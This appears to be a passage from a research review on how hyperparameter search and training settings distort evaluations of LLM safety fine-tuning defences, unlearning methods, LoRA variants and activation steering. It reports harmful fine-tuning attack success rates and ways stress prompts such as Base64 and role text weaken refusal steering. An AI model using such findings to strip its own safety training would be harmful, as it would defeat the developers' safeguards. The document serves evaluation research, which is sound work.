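The authors take their approach from older research on attacks against image classifiers. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to plot attack success against the number of attack steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase success. RepNoise would have failed this check at its highest main learning rate, where a second pass was enough for the attack to succeed.

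### What AsFT's stability claim covers

Yang and colleagues write that AsFT keeps a stable balance between safety and performance over a "two-order-of-magnitude range". This is the recommended range for λ, the strength of the method's own penalty, from 0.1 to 10. The claim covers only changes to λ, with the user's settings held fixed. This stability is useful to a company running a fine-tuning service, but AsFT does not protect released weights, because anyone who trains the model themselves can leave the penalty out.

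Yang and colleagues varied some of the user's settings separately. As the share of harmful examples rose from zero to 20 percent, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 1.6 and 6.8 percent with AsFT but climbed from 2.4 to 46.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the number of examples from 500 to 2,500 made little difference to AsFT. The task mattered more, with a rate of 4 percent after training on news classification and 14.4 percent after training on mathematics.

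The AsFT paper also varied the learning rate and found that AsFT kept harm low over a wider range than SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that rely on added safety data. This is the most relevant evidence for a user who wants to train harder. But the comparison left out Safe LoRA, which came closest to AsFT on harm in the test that varied the share of harmful examples.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and whether the model learned the task

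Most people who fine-tune a model choose settings that make it good at a particular task. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven ordinary tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy, but it also raised attack success substantially more on most tasks. Users who tune for accuracy may therefore pick the more damaging setting without knowing it.

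An earlier study concluded that honest users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the study underestimated the risk because it used cautious learning rates and models with strong initial safety. Their results support this, but they tested only two learning rates, ten times apart, so it's unclear whether a rate in between would give most of the accuracy with much less damage to safety.

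They also tested mixing safety examples into the task data. The share of safety examples is a poor measure of this defence's strength on its own, because the choice of examples also matters. With a share of 1 percent on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 59.2 percent when they chose the examples at random and 13.7 percent when they chose examples that filled gaps in the model's existing safety behaviour.

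A mild training setting can make any defence look good, because a model that has barely changed has had little chance to lose its safety. Huang and colleagues' results for Lisa show this on a task with two labels, where a fifth of the training examples were harmful.

| Training examples | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 | 52.4 | 33.7 |
| 2,000 | 54.0 | 49.5 |
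| 3,000 | 64.3 | 91.2 |
| 5,000 | 68.2 | 93.2 |

Lisa had the lowest average harm of the six methods compared across these rows. But in the first three rows, the model did no better than guessing at the task. Once it had learned the task, harm was more than ten points higher, and Antidote had lower harm at similar accuracy.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose choosing the training settings by task accuracy, as a real user would, and then measuring safety. They trained four models on five datasets using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried two adapter sizes and two choices of layers, and measured accuracy and harm after each of five passes through the training data.

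Harm generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. By the last pass, both 8B models were about as safe as before training. A paper that stopped after one pass would therefore have reported more damage than most users would see. The authors don't know why safety recovers. Their result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found more damage at the setting that taught the task better. But the two studies used different tasks and harm tests, and extra passes may not have the same effect as a higher learning rate.

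The choice of safety test can reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and more harmful on another.

The largest changes in measured harm came from the Qwen models trained on tasks with one-letter or one-word answers. Some of these models then answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and the judge model labelled many of the single letters unsafe. For Qwen 4B trained on a multiple-choice science task, measured harm rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent at the most accurate setting, and much of that rise is probably due to this error. Labelling broken output as harmful is the opposite of the usual problem in steering sweeps. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model.

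They also used their approach to compare plain LoRA with SafeLoRA, the competing method that Yang and colleagues tested. SafeLoRA adjusts the new weights after training to keep them closer to the direction of the original safety training. The table shows SafeLoRA's safest setting and its most accurate one.

| Method and selection rule | Llama 8B, mathematics: accuracy (%) | Harm (%) | Qwen 8B, science: accuracy (%) | Harm (%) |
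|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 | 23.7 | 6.8 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 | 77.7 | 5.7 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 | 67.8 | 6.6 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

On mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA setting loses most of the gain from training and reduces harm by less than one percentage point compared with the most accurate setting. With the most accurate setting, SafeLoRA looks like a good method for this model and task. On science questions with Qwen, it did worse than plain LoRA on both accuracy and harm with either the safest or the most accurate setting.

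Hossain and colleagues used a very different rule to select their results for harmless training data. They report a harm score of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over two kinds of harmless training, but each score is the most harmful of 40 trials that stayed within the accuracy limit. No honest user would search for the most harmful setting, so the figure is a rough upper estimate of accidental damage within the range tested. A typical user who chooses settings by task accuracy could see much less damage.

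## Comparing methods that each have their own strength setting

Whether SafeLoRA beat plain LoRA depended partly on the rule for picking its settings. Which method wins can also depend on the range of values researchers search, and this may explain why ablation outperformed the additive methods on Gemma in *SteeringSafety*.

### When the search decides the winner

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, describe this problem in machine learning generally. Researchers usually compare two algorithms, J and K, by searching a set of hyperparameter values for each and comparing the best results. They can conclude that J beats K or that K beats J, depending on which values they search. Both results can be statistically significant, because a significance test accounts for random variation between runs but not for settings that nobody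 tried.

Their example compares SGD and Adam, two algorithms for updating a model's weights, on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at the defaults, SGD was more accurate. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula, the two did about equally well.

To define a trustworthy comparison, Cooper and colleagues imagine an adversary with a compute budget t. The adversary can run any allowed search with any random seed, delete unwelcome results and show researchers the rest. A procedure for drawing conclusions is defended if it satisfies

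not (◇B(p) and ◇B(not p))

Here p is a claim such as "J beats K", B(p) means the researchers conclude p, and ◇ means the adversary can reliably make this happen within budget t. If an adversary can get researchers to accept a claim, it must therefore be unable to get them to accept the opposite claim. The adversary represents the worst case, so the defence also covers honest researchers who happen to choose a lucky range.

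One rule that meets this condition is to accept p only if the results support it and no search within the budget could have supported the opposite. Researchers can rarely check that directly, so the paper gives a version for random search, which draws settings from a chosen distribution:

1. Run K × R trials.
2. Split them into R groups of K trials.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group in the usual way, by looking at the best results.
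4. Accept the conclusion only if all R groups agree.

This procedure is defended if

R ≥ √(t × exp(γK) / K)

The constant γ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ, so that no setting is more than exp(γ) times as likely under one as under another. Suppose the adversary can run 10,000 trials and K is 10. If γ is 0.1, R has to be 53, so an honest researcher needs 530 trials. If γ is 1, the researcher needs almost 47,000, more than the adversary's 10,000. And if one distribution includes values that another leaves out, no number of trials is enough. The guarantee therefore protects against luck and small differences between searches, but not against a search range that ends too early.

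Cooper and colleagues first set the search range for ε, shifting it until Adam's accuracy began to fall, and then ran 200 trials per algorithm. They took 10,000 random subsamples of the results and counted how many supported the claim that SGD beats Adam, rather than requiring all of them to agree. About 79 percent contradicted it. A researcher who required 75 percent agreement would therefore reject the claim, but with a threshold of 80 percent the result would be inconclusive.

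### Two unlearning methods that swap places

Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts about a person, while keeping everything else. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine of these methods on models that read both images and text. Its benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. A method's score is its average performance on knowledge the model should keep minus its average performance on knowledge the model should forget, using questions and images that did not appear in training.

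One study compared two unlearning methods on the model LLaVA 1.5 7B. KL Min trains the model away from the correct answers to the questions it should forget, with a KL penalty that keeps its other answers close to the original model's. RMU pushes the activations for unwanted knowledge towards a random vector. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly did better, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min did better by a wide margin. A benchmark that ran both methods at only one of these rates would have found a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on which rate it used.

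Chew and colleagues also checked how eight earlier benchmarks chose their settings, using the released code when the paper didn't include this information. They list five that applied the same settings to every method, two that set them separately for each method, and one as unspecified. These counts are slightly uncertain because their introduction cites one of the two benchmarks listed under separate settings as an example of shared settings.

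The researchers tuned each method separately, choosing the settings based on results on the training data. The table shows six of the nine methods, with scores averaged from the paper's test results. Before unlearning, LLaVA scored −3.8 and Qwen3-VL 8B scored −1.5.

| Method | Learning rate chosen, LLaVA | Score, LLaVA | Learning rate chosen, Qwen | Score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | 0.00005 | 60.9 | 0.00001 | 53.6 |
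| IDK | 0.0002 | 34.4 | 0.0002 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | 0.00005 | 34.0 | 0.00002 | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0001 | 31.1 | 0.0001 | 59.0 |
| RMU | 0.00005 | 17.9 | 0.00005 | 31.3 |
| MANU | — | 4.2 | — | 21.6 |

MANU removes neurons instead of training, so it has no learning rate to tune. It had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark but finished far behind on GEMMU. Tuning may not fully explain the reversal, since GEMMU also uses different knowledge and unseen test questions.

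Every learning rate in the table is the highest one tried for that method and model. Across all eight methods that have a learning rate, 11 of the 16 choices were at the top of the range. KL Min's result on Qwen is the most doubtful. Its search there stopped at 0.00002, although on LLaVA it had looked useless at 0.00001 and worked at 0.00005. Its score of 0.6 may therefore mean only that the search ended too soon, in which case RMU's lead on Qwen is also due to the range of learning rates tried. IDK, which trains the model to answer that it doesn't know, had practically no effect on Qwen's fruit questions until the highest of its four learning rates, so a search that stopped one step earlier would have missed its effect there.

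### What remained of the LoRA gains

Research on LoRA has the same problem on a larger scale. Many papers propose a variant and report that it beats plain LoRA, sometimes by a lot. One variant, DoRA, reportedly improved commonsense reasoning by 37.2 percent, and a later one, LoFT, reportedly improved on DoRA by 40 percent.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) audited 64 such papers, 54 of them from major conferences or journals. They counted the learning rate as tuned only if the paper had tried at least three values for plain LoRA, not just for the new method. By this rule, 46 of the 64 papers did not tune the learning rate. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each training step) and the rank (the size of the adapter). Many papers that did tune reported only the best result, so readers can't check whether the range contained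 each method's best value.

They then tested plain LoRA and nine variants on Qwen3 0.6B, with learning rates that spanned three orders of magnitude. When each method used its own best rate, all ten scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another on mathematics. In tests of fewer variants on larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps were mostly one or two points. The next table shows why comparing methods at a single fixed rate could suggest much larger gaps. It gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B on mathematics with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the main components of the original weights.

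| Learning rate (rounded) | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.00006 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

PiSSA leads by about five points at the low rates and loses at the high ones. The best results, 20.7 and 20.5 percent, differ by less than the variation between repeated runs.

Lee and colleagues explain the different ranges by the curvature of the loss at the start of training. When the loss curves steeply, a large step overshoots the minimum, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the largest curvature. On Qwen3, PiSSA's starting point was about ten times as curved as plain LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. This gives reason to expect that methods need different learning rates, and that no single rate would allow a fair comparison of all of them.

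These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not safety, and some variants may still help. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers searched learning rates widely and still reported a gain of about 2 percent. But a reader who sees a large gain at a single learning rate should first suspect that the baseline was poorly tuned.

### Equal search budgets

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of trials. This stops researchers from spending weeks on their own method and running the baseline only once. But the comparison can still be badly unfair if the methods are all tested on the same list of values. A grid of learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00006 would give PiSSA and plain LoRA the same number of trials but still leave PiSSA almost five points ahead.

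A fairer procedure combines the equal budget with a separate range for each method:

1. Fix the number of trials, the validation data and the selection rule for all methods.
2. Run a few widely spaced values for each method, and extend the range until performance falls at both ends.
3. Spend the remaining trials near the best value, counting the earlier ones towards the budget.
4. Compare the chosen settings on separate test data.

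Methods with more settings are harder to tune with the same number of trials. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method, plus three values of a second setting for RMU, NPO and SCRUB. They varied one setting at a time, which takes fewer runs than trying every combination but can miss a good pair. Four trials may be enough for one method and far too few for another, so the ranking can change with the number of trials. Reporting the expected best score for each number of trials would show this.

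A comparison with equal search budgets also needs a definition of "best." If one method has a stronger effect and the other produces better text, more searching won't determine which is preferable.

### Comparing at equal coherence

A matched comparison tests methods at strengths that lower a second measure, such as coherence, by the same amount. In this invented example, researchers test two steering methods whose strengths use different units, and they measure the effect as the share of answers that show the intended behaviour.

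| Method A: strength | Coherence | Effect (%) | Method B: strength | Coherence | Effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 20 | 10 | 94 | 12 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 86 | 36 |
| 3 | 78 | 52 | 30 | 76 | 66 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 58 | 80 |

B has the larger maximum effect, 80 percent to A's 60, but most users would not accept text that incoherent. At a coherence of 90, A is clearly better. The table shows an effect of 40 percent for A, and the researchers can estimate B's effect by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring results. A coherence of 90 is halfway between 94 and 86, so B's estimated effect is halfway between 12 and 36 percent, which is 24 percent.

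At a coherence of 80, the same calculation gives an effect of 50 percent for A and 54 percent for B. The two curves cross at a coherence of 82, where both methods have an effect of 48 percent. A is the better choice for researchers who need coherence above 82, and B for those who can accept less.

A coherence floor can lead to the wrong choice of method when the tested strengths are far apart. With a floor of 80, the strongest permitted settings are 2 for A and 20 for B, and A scores higher, 40 to 36. But coherence at those settings is 90 for A and 86 for B, so both methods could be made stronger before reaching the floor. Interpolating both scores to a coherence of 80 puts B ahead. Interpolation assumes a straight line between results, so the best check is to rerun both methods at strengths that should give a coherence of 80.

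### A matched comparison on real models

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Steer Like the LLM* for steering towards three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each method, they ran a binary search over strengths from 0 to 10, like the one Ghasemi and colleagues used, to get close to a target coherence. Then they interpolated the trait score between the nearest results on either side of the target.

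The comparison used two coherence targets, 80 out of 100 and the level the model reached when a prompt asked for the trait. Prompting has no strength to adjust, so it is natural to match the other methods to it. The table gives trait scores for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
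| Trained vector, one layer | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | — | 71.6 |

The first two rows are a real example of curves that cross. The difference between averages beats the trained vector by four points at a coherence of 80 but loses to it by more than 17 points at prompting's coherence. On the study's two Llama models, the trained vector did better at both coherence levels.

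A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's own method. It learns to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, so the change it makes varies from token to token. When its outputs were as coherent as prompting's, it beat prompting by 12 points on Qwen and by about one point on each Llama model, a lead too small to mean much.

The same paper shows that, without matching, versions of a method with similar accuracy can differ widely in coherence. In a test of formatting instructions, the strength of A-PSR stayed at 1. On Gemma 2 9B, one way of training it gave 71.9 percent accuracy and a coherence of 82.3, while another gave 71.3 percent and 95.1. The second version is almost certainly the better choice because it is much more coherent and nearly as accurate.

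Matching methods on coherence equalises only the judge's coherence scores. Heyman and Vandeputte told their judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100 if it was coherent, so methods matched this way may still differ in other side effects.

### Matching unlearning methods by mixing weights

Unlearning methods change the weights, which allows another way of matching. Researchers can blend the unlearned model with the original:

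mixed weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × unlearned weights

One way to compare unlearning methods is to mix each unlearned model's weights with the original model's, where m = 0 gives the original model and m = 1 gives the fully unlearned one. For each method, the comparison uses the largest m at which the mixed model keeps, say, 95 percent of the original's score on the knowledge it should retain, and measures how much that mixed model has forgotten. This requires no further training. If the method trained a LoRA adapter, mixing just multiplies the adapter's contribution by m.

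The procedure gives every method the same retention, but it compares models that the methods did not produce. A developer who plans to release the unlearned model as it is needs results for that model. Performance also may not change smoothly between the two sets of weights, and mixing may restore the unwanted knowledge sooner than the lost abilities.

Mixing also can't replace tuning, because it can only weaken a change. KL Min on Qwen had kept nearly all the knowledge it was meant to retain, so it would be compared at m = 1 and still appear ineffective. Testing whether the method works would require a higher learning rate. As with coherence, the best method may depend on the chosen level, so a result at 95 percent retention may not hold at 80 percent.

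### SteerScope compares whole curves

Plotting the full tradeoff avoids picking one level. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SteerScope, a test suite of 15 measures. Most were steering methods, from simple differences between averages to networks that generate a vector from a description of the concept. The comparison also included LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting.

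One of the 15 measures is how clearly the answers express the target concept, which GPT-4o mini rates from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the request
- knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues ran the tests that needed less compute on 500 concepts and the more compute-intensive ones on 50. They limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts because it took so much compute.

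To draw the curves, they ran each adjustable method at a series of strengths. At each one, they calculated how much every side-effect measure had worsened compared with the unsteered model, as a fraction of that measure's full scale, and averaged the eleven results:

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10 percent of their scales. The plot shows this composite against the gain in concept expression, up to the strength at which expression peaks.

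Side effects generally grew with concept expression. On both models, some steering methods expressed the concept more than prompting did, but every one that did had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, for example, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs the concept expressed as strongly as possible may still prefer A-PSR and accept the larger side effects.

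This seems to conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's results, in which A-PSR beat prompting at equal coherence. A-PSR had also beaten prompting on AxBench, which scores only the concept, relevance and fluency. The studies use different models and concepts, but much of the disagreement probably comes from which losses they count. SteerScope penalizes A-PSR for losses that a coherence judge is told to ignore.

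The composite also has weaknesses. Because its weights are equal, a method that halved the model's mathematics score and harmed nothing else would score only about 0.05. A 30-point rise in compliance with harmful requests would add less than 0.03. Improvements count as negative damage, so they can cancel losses elsewhere, unlike in the entanglement score that Siu and colleagues used. Some methods improved side-effect measures at low strengths, but the improvement disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector. Rankings also differed between measures, so the curve for a single measure is more useful to someone concerned mainly with that measure.

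SteerScope applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20 on both models instead of tuning the layer for each method. Developers had trained three of the methods for that layer. SteerScope took the strengths from each method's established range. A method that works better at another layer, or beyond its usual range, could have a better curve than the one in the plot. The prompting results also depended on the choice of prompt. On the smaller model, a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 points, while a fixed template raised expression by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30.

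For the tests on languages and training data, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method, the one with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency on the evaluation prompts themselves. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they are. The next table shows results for four methods on the smaller model. Retention is the average gain in the combined score across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, divided by the gain in English.

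| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With the difference between averages, the same strength produced the same concept gain on prompts in the other languages as in English, but more than twice the loss of relevance. A curve measured only in English would not have shown this. By contrast, the concept gain of FLAS, which uses a network shared across concepts, fell to 0.47 outside English.

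The amount of training data also affected the ranking. The difference between averages kept much of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR needed far more to approach its full performance. The method that does better with little data could therefore do worse when data is plentiful, even if the researchers tune both methods carefully.

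## Measuring how much a gain depends on the setting

Two methods can have the same best score even though one works over a wide range of strengths and the other only near a single value. The second is riskier to use because a change of model, task or prompts can move the best strength away from the one its developers picked. Several measures quantify this risk, and most can be calculated from a sweep that researchers have already run.

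### The width of the usable range

The simplest measure is a ratio:

width = largest usable strength / smallest usable strength

A width of 1 means only one value works, and a width of 10 means the user can be off by a large factor without much harm. The width is a ratio, so its units cancel and readers can compare vectors of different lengths.

In the invented sweep, harmful answers fell from 40 percent to 30, 14, 5 and 0 percent at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a usable strength has to cut harmful answers by at least 10 points, keep at least 90 percent of answers readable and keep exam accuracy at 60 percent or higher, the smallest usable strength is 1. The largest is about 2.2, where a straight line between the measured results drops to 90 percent readability. The width is therefore about 2.2.

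That figure depends heavily on the floors. With floors of 60 percent for readability and 50 percent for accuracy, the width rises to 4.1. With the original floors but a required cut of 20 points, it falls to 1.3. Widths from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same floors.

The grid also limits how precisely a sweep can measure the width. Without the straight lines, this sweep shows only that 1 and 2 are usable and 4 is not, so the true width is between 2 and 4. If every strength in a sweep works, the measured width is only a lower bound.

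The width, like the ratio for a sweep's whole range, assumes that doubling the strength doubles the push. That isn't true for contrastive decoding, so researchers should calculate its width from the effective weight.

### The gap between tuned and fixed settings

A method can have a wide usable range on every task and still need a different strength for each. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this for algorithms that learn by trial and error:

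gap = mean of each task's best score − best mean score of any single setting

In this invented example, the scores are gains from steering.

| Strength | Gain on task A | Gain on task B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Retuning the strength for each task gives gains of 20 and 18, a mean of 19. The best single strength for both tasks is 2, which gives a mean gain of 12.5. The gap is 6.5, so about a third of the tuned gain depends on retuning. AxBench picks a new steering factor for every concept and therefore reports only the tuned mean. If it also reported the gap, users could see how much they lose by keeping one factor.

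A small gap isn't always a sign that a method works well, since a method that does nothing on any task has a gap of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot the gap against the tuned score. They also warn that the choice of tasks affects the result. Adding a task C on which every strength gains 10 would lower the gap in the example from 6.5 to 4.3 without making the method any less sensitive on A and B. A coarse grid of strengths can hide even more of the sensitivity. If the researchers had tried only strengths of 1 and 4, the gap would have been 1.

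The task scores also need to be on a common scale, or the task with the largest numbers will dominate the mean. Adkins and colleagues rescale each task's scores so that the 5th percentile of all observed results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Rescaling the scores another way could change the gap.

The researchers applied the measure to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and to six variants that rescale its inputs or learning signals. Others had promoted some of these variants as easier to tune. The researchers tried 625 combinations of four hyperparameters on five simulated robots, with 200 runs of each. None of the six variants clearly raised the tuned score while lowering the gap. Three raised both, and in two of those the gap grew by more than the score. A published improvement can therefore come partly from a method's greater benefit from tuning. These comparisons stayed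 mostly the same when any one robot was dropped.

Adkins and colleagues excluded settings at which more than 10 percent of runs diverged, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that didn't. This makes slightly unstable settings look better than they are. The practice would matter more for steering, where it would be a little like discarding unreadable answers before scoring.

They also count how many hyperparameters someone has to retune per task to reach 95 percent of the tuned mean. Suppose a steering method has a tuned mean of 19 when researchers retune both the layer and the strength, and 18.5 when they retune only the strength. The count is one, because 18.5 is above the threshold of 18.05 and the layer can stay fixed.

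### The expected best score after a number of trials

The gap doesn't tell readers how many trials a good score takes. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate this from the results of a single random search. They sort the B observed scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, and calculate

expected best after n trials = sum of vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The part in brackets is the probability that the i-th score is the highest of n random draws from the list, with repeats allowed. For observed gains of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20, the expected best gain is 8.4 with one trial, 11.8 with two and 16.4 with five. A rival method that always gains 9 would therefore come out ahead with one trial but behind with two.

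On a sentiment classification task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but a lower one with more. If a paper reports only the best result of a long search, readers learn little about what they would get from a short one.

The formula treats trials as independent draws from one distribution, which suits random search but not a fixed grid. A researcher wouldn't test the same strength twice, and with only two trials would choose two well-separated strengths rather than two at random. The result would also depend on which strengths the grid happened to include. Adding two strengths with no gain to the example lowers the one-trial figure from 8.4 to 6, although the method is the same. The formula doesn't suit the binary searches in some steering papers either, because each trial there depends on the one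 before.

Researchers who want this curve for a steering vector can draw strengths at random on a logarithmic scale. They have to state the range, because a range full of useless values lowers every point on the curve. The formula can't predict the result of a search longer than B trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) disputed the formula in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proving that its estimates are too low on average. The formula allows the same result to be drawn more than once, so five draws from the five gains miss the 20 about a third of the time, even though five real trials produced it. They propose averaging the maximum over every possible group of n different results, which removes the bias.

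| Trials | Original formula | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 20 |

In one simulation with 25 trials per method, the original formula picked the wrong winner for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Bootstrap confidence intervals, which researchers compute by resampling their own results, should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time. With 50 observed trials and a budget of 20, they contained it only about 70 percent of the time.

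*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) is a reply from the team that proposed the original formula. It accepts that the formula is biased, but shows that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. In the paper's simulation, the original was closer to the truth on average. When the paper compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials of each, the unbiased formula more often picked the worse one. The paper recommends the original.

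That last test set n equal to the number of trials run. The unbiased formula then returns the best score observed, as with the 20 in the table, which makes this its noisiest case. Dodge and colleagues found that the curves looked roughly the same with 100 trials. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly when researchers report the expected best for nearly as many trials as they ran, and they can avoid most of the problem by stopping the curve earlier.

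### Why the best of several results looks too good

A short calculation shows how much researchers overstate a gain when they pick a strength and report its score on the same prompts. Suppose five strengths are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and researchers test each on 50 separate prompts. By chance, the measured rates will differ, and the highest will average about 58 percent. The size of this inflation is roughly

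inflation ≈ c × √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the true rate and N is the number of prompts per setting. The factor c depends on the number of settings and is about 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. In the example, the square root is 7.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.16 gives an inflation of 8.2 points. With 500 prompts per setting, the inflation would be 2.6 points.

The formula also shows why it is unfair to try more settings for one method than for another, even when all settings are equally good. If each setting is tested on 50 prompts, a new method that tries 20 settings gains about 13 points from luck over a baseline that tries only one.

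Testing all strengths on the same prompts reduces the inflation, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises the scores at every strength. If the results for any two strengths have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 4 points. Some inflation remains because part of the noise still differs between strengths.

Inflation can also widen the gap between tuned and fixed settings. Suppose two tasks are like the one in the example, and that strength makes no real difference on either. The tuned mean comes out about 8 points too high and the best fixed mean about 6 points too high, so noise alone produces a gap of about 2 points.

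Measuring the chosen strength once on held-out prompts removes the bias, and the average result in the example is then 50 percent. The bias returns if researchers choose another strength after seeing the held-out score. For this reason, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends first finding the best setting and checking that it isn't at the edge of the range, then running the experiment again with that setting.

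*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal that may show inflation in steering. One method had a win rate of 71 percent at the best positive strength for each pair, but an average change of −0.004 at a fixed strength. If noise alone decided every result, the better of two independent tries would still come out ahead 75 percent of the time. Pinto doesn't estimate how much of the contrast comes from selection, because Agarwal did not publish the variances needed.

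### A fixed strength under stress

Held-out prompts usually come from the same source as the prompts used for tuning. Real prompts vary more, and people who deploy a steering vector are unlikely to retune it whenever the prompts change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses one strength per method on calibration data and keeps it fixed while changing the prompts. The benchmark adds text that gives the model a role, puts the question in a different template, translates it, or encodes it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

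All their tests are multiple-choice, and the main score is the average probability the model assigns to the target answer. The table shows this score for Llama 2 7B with CAA and with ITI, another steering method.

| Behaviour and method | Unsteered | Steered | Role text | New template | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, CAA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, ITI | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
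| Refusal, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Ding and colleagues measure robustness as

retention = score under stress / score on ordinary prompts

For CAA on hallucination, retention after adding role text is 0.67 / 0.78, or 86 percent. This figure can understate the loss because the unsteered model already scored 0.59. If role text doesn't change the unsteered score, the gain shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08, which is less than half its original size. A vector with no effect could even have a retention of 100 percent. Dividing the gains instead of the scores would fix this, but researchers would also have to run the unsteered model under every stress condition.

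The same missing baseline makes the Base64 results hard to interpret. Across four models, both behaviours and both methods, the score under Base64 was between 0.46 and 0.51. The vectors may have stopped working, or the models may have been unable to read the question. The changes in role and template are better evidence about steering, and their effects are mixed. On Llama 2 13B, role text raised CAA's refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86.

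Ding and colleagues judge each method by three pass-or-fail tests, which they call gates. A method has to control the behaviour reliably on ordinary prompts, preserve general abilities, and keep enough of its score under the worst stress condition. They applied CAA and ITI to refusal on four models. All eight combinations failed the control test. CAA passed the ability test on all four models, while ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the stress test. Using the worst condition instead of the average matters a lot, because CAA on Llama 2 7B retained 92 percent of its score on average but only 66 percent under the worst condition.

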